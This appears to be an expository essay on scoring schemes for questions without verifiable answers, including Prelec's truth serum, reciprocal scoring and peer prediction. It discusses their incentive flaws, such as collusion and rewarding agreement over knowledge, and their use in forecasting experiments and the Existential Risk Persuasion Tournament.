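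The payment for predicting other moderators' answers needs few assumptions. The organiser can observe those answers, so a moderator maximises their expected payment by predicting honestly, even if the others lie or guess. This holds for a panel of any size if the organiser leaves out the moderator's own answer when scoring the prediction.

If the organiser counts a moderator's own answer in the result she is predicting, she can influence that result on a small panel. Suppose she is one of five moderators and expects each of the others to say "offensive" with probability 0.7, independently. If she makes the best prediction in each case, her expected loss is 0.112 when she says "offensive" and 0.073 when she says "not offensive". The prediction payment then gives her a reason to say "not offensive", whatever she thinks of the comment.

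### Paying for the answer as well

The other part of Prelec's payment rewards the respondent's own answer. Someone who gives answer y receives

log(s_y / g_y)

where g_y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. The payment is positive when the answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. A single prediction of zero would make g_y zero and the payment infinite, which is another reason to set a minimum.

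People can earn more by answering honestly even when they think they are in the minority, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 90% or 50% of moderators find a comment offensive, and considers the two equally likely. The table shows what each moderator expects if there are many others and they all answer honestly.

| Moderator's real opinion | Expected share saying "not offensive" | Expected payment for saying "offensive" | Expected payment for saying "not offensive" |
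|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 24% | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| Not offensive | 43% | −0.19 | 0.20 |

A moderator who isn't offended expects to be in the minority, but she still gains by answering honestly because she expects the offended moderators to underestimate how many people agree with her.

This result depends on respondents starting with the same beliefs, people with different opinions making different predictions, and everyone else being honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the scheme needs an infinite number of respondents for honesty even to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.

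Moderators could also collude. If the two parts have equal weight, the payments to all respondents add up to zero. If all the moderators agreed to say "offensive" and predict 100%, each would receive zero. Honest moderators also receive zero on average, so the colluders would lose no money by not reading the comment.

### Reciprocal scoring

Lehmann (2024) reviews the many schemes that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. Reciprocal scoring is one of the simplest. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters into two teams and paying each person a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

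They first tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, share prices and temperatures. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the accuracy group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes.

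The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | Best estimate | Five percentiles combined |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The accuracy and reciprocal groups did not differ significantly on best estimates, and both beat the control group. However, the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that is trying to be right. The panel would not have that incentive on a question nobody can settle.

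The other study had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect Covid-19 deaths in the United States, with a bonus for matching the other team's predictions. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of these rankings, such as the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but not the high ranking of stay-at-home orders.

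The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, but their forecasts were far too low. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and their typical 95th percentile was 300,000. By late September, the country had already recorded nearly 317,000. The pandemic was hard for anyone to predict, so the scoring method may not have caused the error. But a forecaster who shared this error would still have earned a good reciprocal score.

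### A median or the whole split

Reciprocal scoring gives a forecaster no credit for foreseeing that experts will disagree, because it scores only the prediction of their median. The median is 5% whether eleven experts all put a risk at 5% or six say 5% and five say 50%. An organiser who wants to know about the split could sort the experts' answers into ranges, ask forecasters to predict the share in each, and use a strictly proper score such as the ranked probability score.

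Even when forecasters predict a median, their best forecast depends on the penalty. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the other team's median will be 1% and a 40% chance that it will be 11%, her best forecast is 5% if the penalty is the squared distance but 1% if it is the absolute distance.

Percentiles of an uncertain outcome need another rule. For the last column of the table, Karger and colleagues added up the squared distances between the outcome and each participant's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In their example, someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees gets a penalty of 1,125 when the temperature turns out to be 75. Someone who gave 80 degrees for all five would get a penalty of 125.

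This measure favors narrow ranges even when a wide range matches what the forecaster believes. The accuracy group scored significantly better than the reciprocal group, but its typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so part of its advantage may come from the measure. Under a proper rule for the 5th percentile, the penalty is 0.05 for each degree the outcome falls above the forecast and 0.95 for each degree it falls below.

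### Risk aversion and prizes

A strictly proper score encourages honesty only in people who want the highest expected payment. Suppose a moderator believes that a random colleague will say "offensive" with probability 0.7, and she receives $100 times one minus the squared error of her prediction. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, her best prediction is about 0.65, because predicting closer to 0.5 makes the payment less variable.

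An expert has less reason to hedge her prediction if the organiser scores it against the share of a large panel that gives each answer, because those shares vary less than one person's answer. The organiser can also remove the reason to hedge by using the score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize.

Prizes for the top few forecasters have the opposite effect. With five prizes for more than 400 people, a merely good score earns nothing, so a bold forecast may be worth the risk. Both the accuracy and reciprocal groups in the 2021 experiment had this incentive.

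### When agreement pays better than knowledge

The central objection to these schemes is that they are proper for predicting what other people will say, and other people may be wrong. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert paid to match their answers should also say Florida, even though the answer is Maine.

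They also describe graders who can judge an essay by its quality, its writing or its length. In their example, two graders agree 58% of the time if they judge quality, 82% of the time if they judge only the writing, and every time if they judge only the length, even though length is unrelated to quality.

In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, reciprocal scoring leads to honest estimates. Each forecaster has an unbiased private estimate and cares about both being right and matching the others. However, the model assumes that forecasters share no other information about the answer. Suppose there is a published estimate of 200,000 deaths, and a forecaster's own equally reliable evidence points to 300,000. Her honest forecast is 250,000. If she cares equally about being right and matching the others, and they all reason as she does, she will report about 233,000. If everyone cares only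 about matching, they will all report 200,000, and the organiser will learn nothing from their private evidence.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. After the Covid-19 tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They estimated the average difference at 15%. The most common reason they gave was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

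*Peer prediction*, a related scheme, turns each person's answer into a prediction of someone else's answer and scores that prediction with a proper rule. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others in which online workers answered truthfully more often when they received a flat fee than under peer prediction.

One possible explanation is that respondents can earn more by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. In the earlier example of a comment that offends either 90% or 50% of moderators, honest moderators have an average penalty of 0.40 under peer prediction with the Brier score, but if they all say "offensive" the penalty is 0.12. Kong and colleagues show how to adjust the scheme so that honest respondents earn the most, for yes/no answers when the organiser knows the respondents' starting beliefs. They also caution that the workers' task took little effort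 and that nobody had told the workers honesty could be in their interest.

### The defenders' replies

*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the defence that if all teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on. Karger and colleagues support this with a game in which three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If everyone knows that one of them always does careful research, the other two have to do the same to win.

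The argument is weaker for the payments Karger and colleagues actually propose. If eleven members of a twelve-person team give a conventional answer, one careful member cannot change the median. Most of the team has to be careful, so the researchers recommend recruiting people with strong records and requiring them to contribute to team discussions.

They also argue that large teams solve the problem of private information. If each person on a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.5%. But for a team of 12, like those in their study, the chance is 28%. Anyone who does find the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

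For the truth serum, they cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which it improved honesty in online surveys.

Kong and Schoenebeck try to reward expertise directly, assuming that experts know what less informed people will say. Their schemes ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what less informed people would answer, and they pay more for information that is harder to obtain. They also describe a method by Prelec and others that chooses the most common answer relative to people's predictions. If 30% of people say Maine but the average prediction was 15%, Maine can win even though most people say Florida. This method beats a majority vote in some cases and loses in others.

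*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) treats another person's answer as a noisy measurement of the truth and corrects the score for estimated error rates. On seven datasets of human judgements, the corrected scores ranked people's answers in much the same way as proper scores based on the truth. The method assumes that each question has a correct answer and that, given that answer, people's errors are independent. It therefore doesn't apply when whether people find a comment offensive depends on their values, and it can't correct a misconception that most people share about one particular question.

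### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about prizes for accuracy should predict that it won't happen. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, addressed this problem partly through reciprocal scoring. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, also on Astral Codex Ten, most of the money rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of nearer events and correct guesses about other people's forecasts.

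The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The rewards for predicting others' forecasts didn't push everyone to the same answer, although each group may still have had its own conventional answer.

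The announcement also reports that participants who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because someone with typical views can predict the panel's views just by reporting their own.

Later results weaken the argument for relying on people with good records. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with views about long-term risks, so it gives little guidance on whose long-term forecasts are worth matching. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. A reciprocal score based on the superforecasters' median would have rewarded people for underestimating AI progress as much as the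 superforecasters did.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such scores to supplement measures of accuracy. An organiser could include some questions that will have answers within a year or two, and check whether the people who best predict the panel's responses are also the most accurate on those questions.
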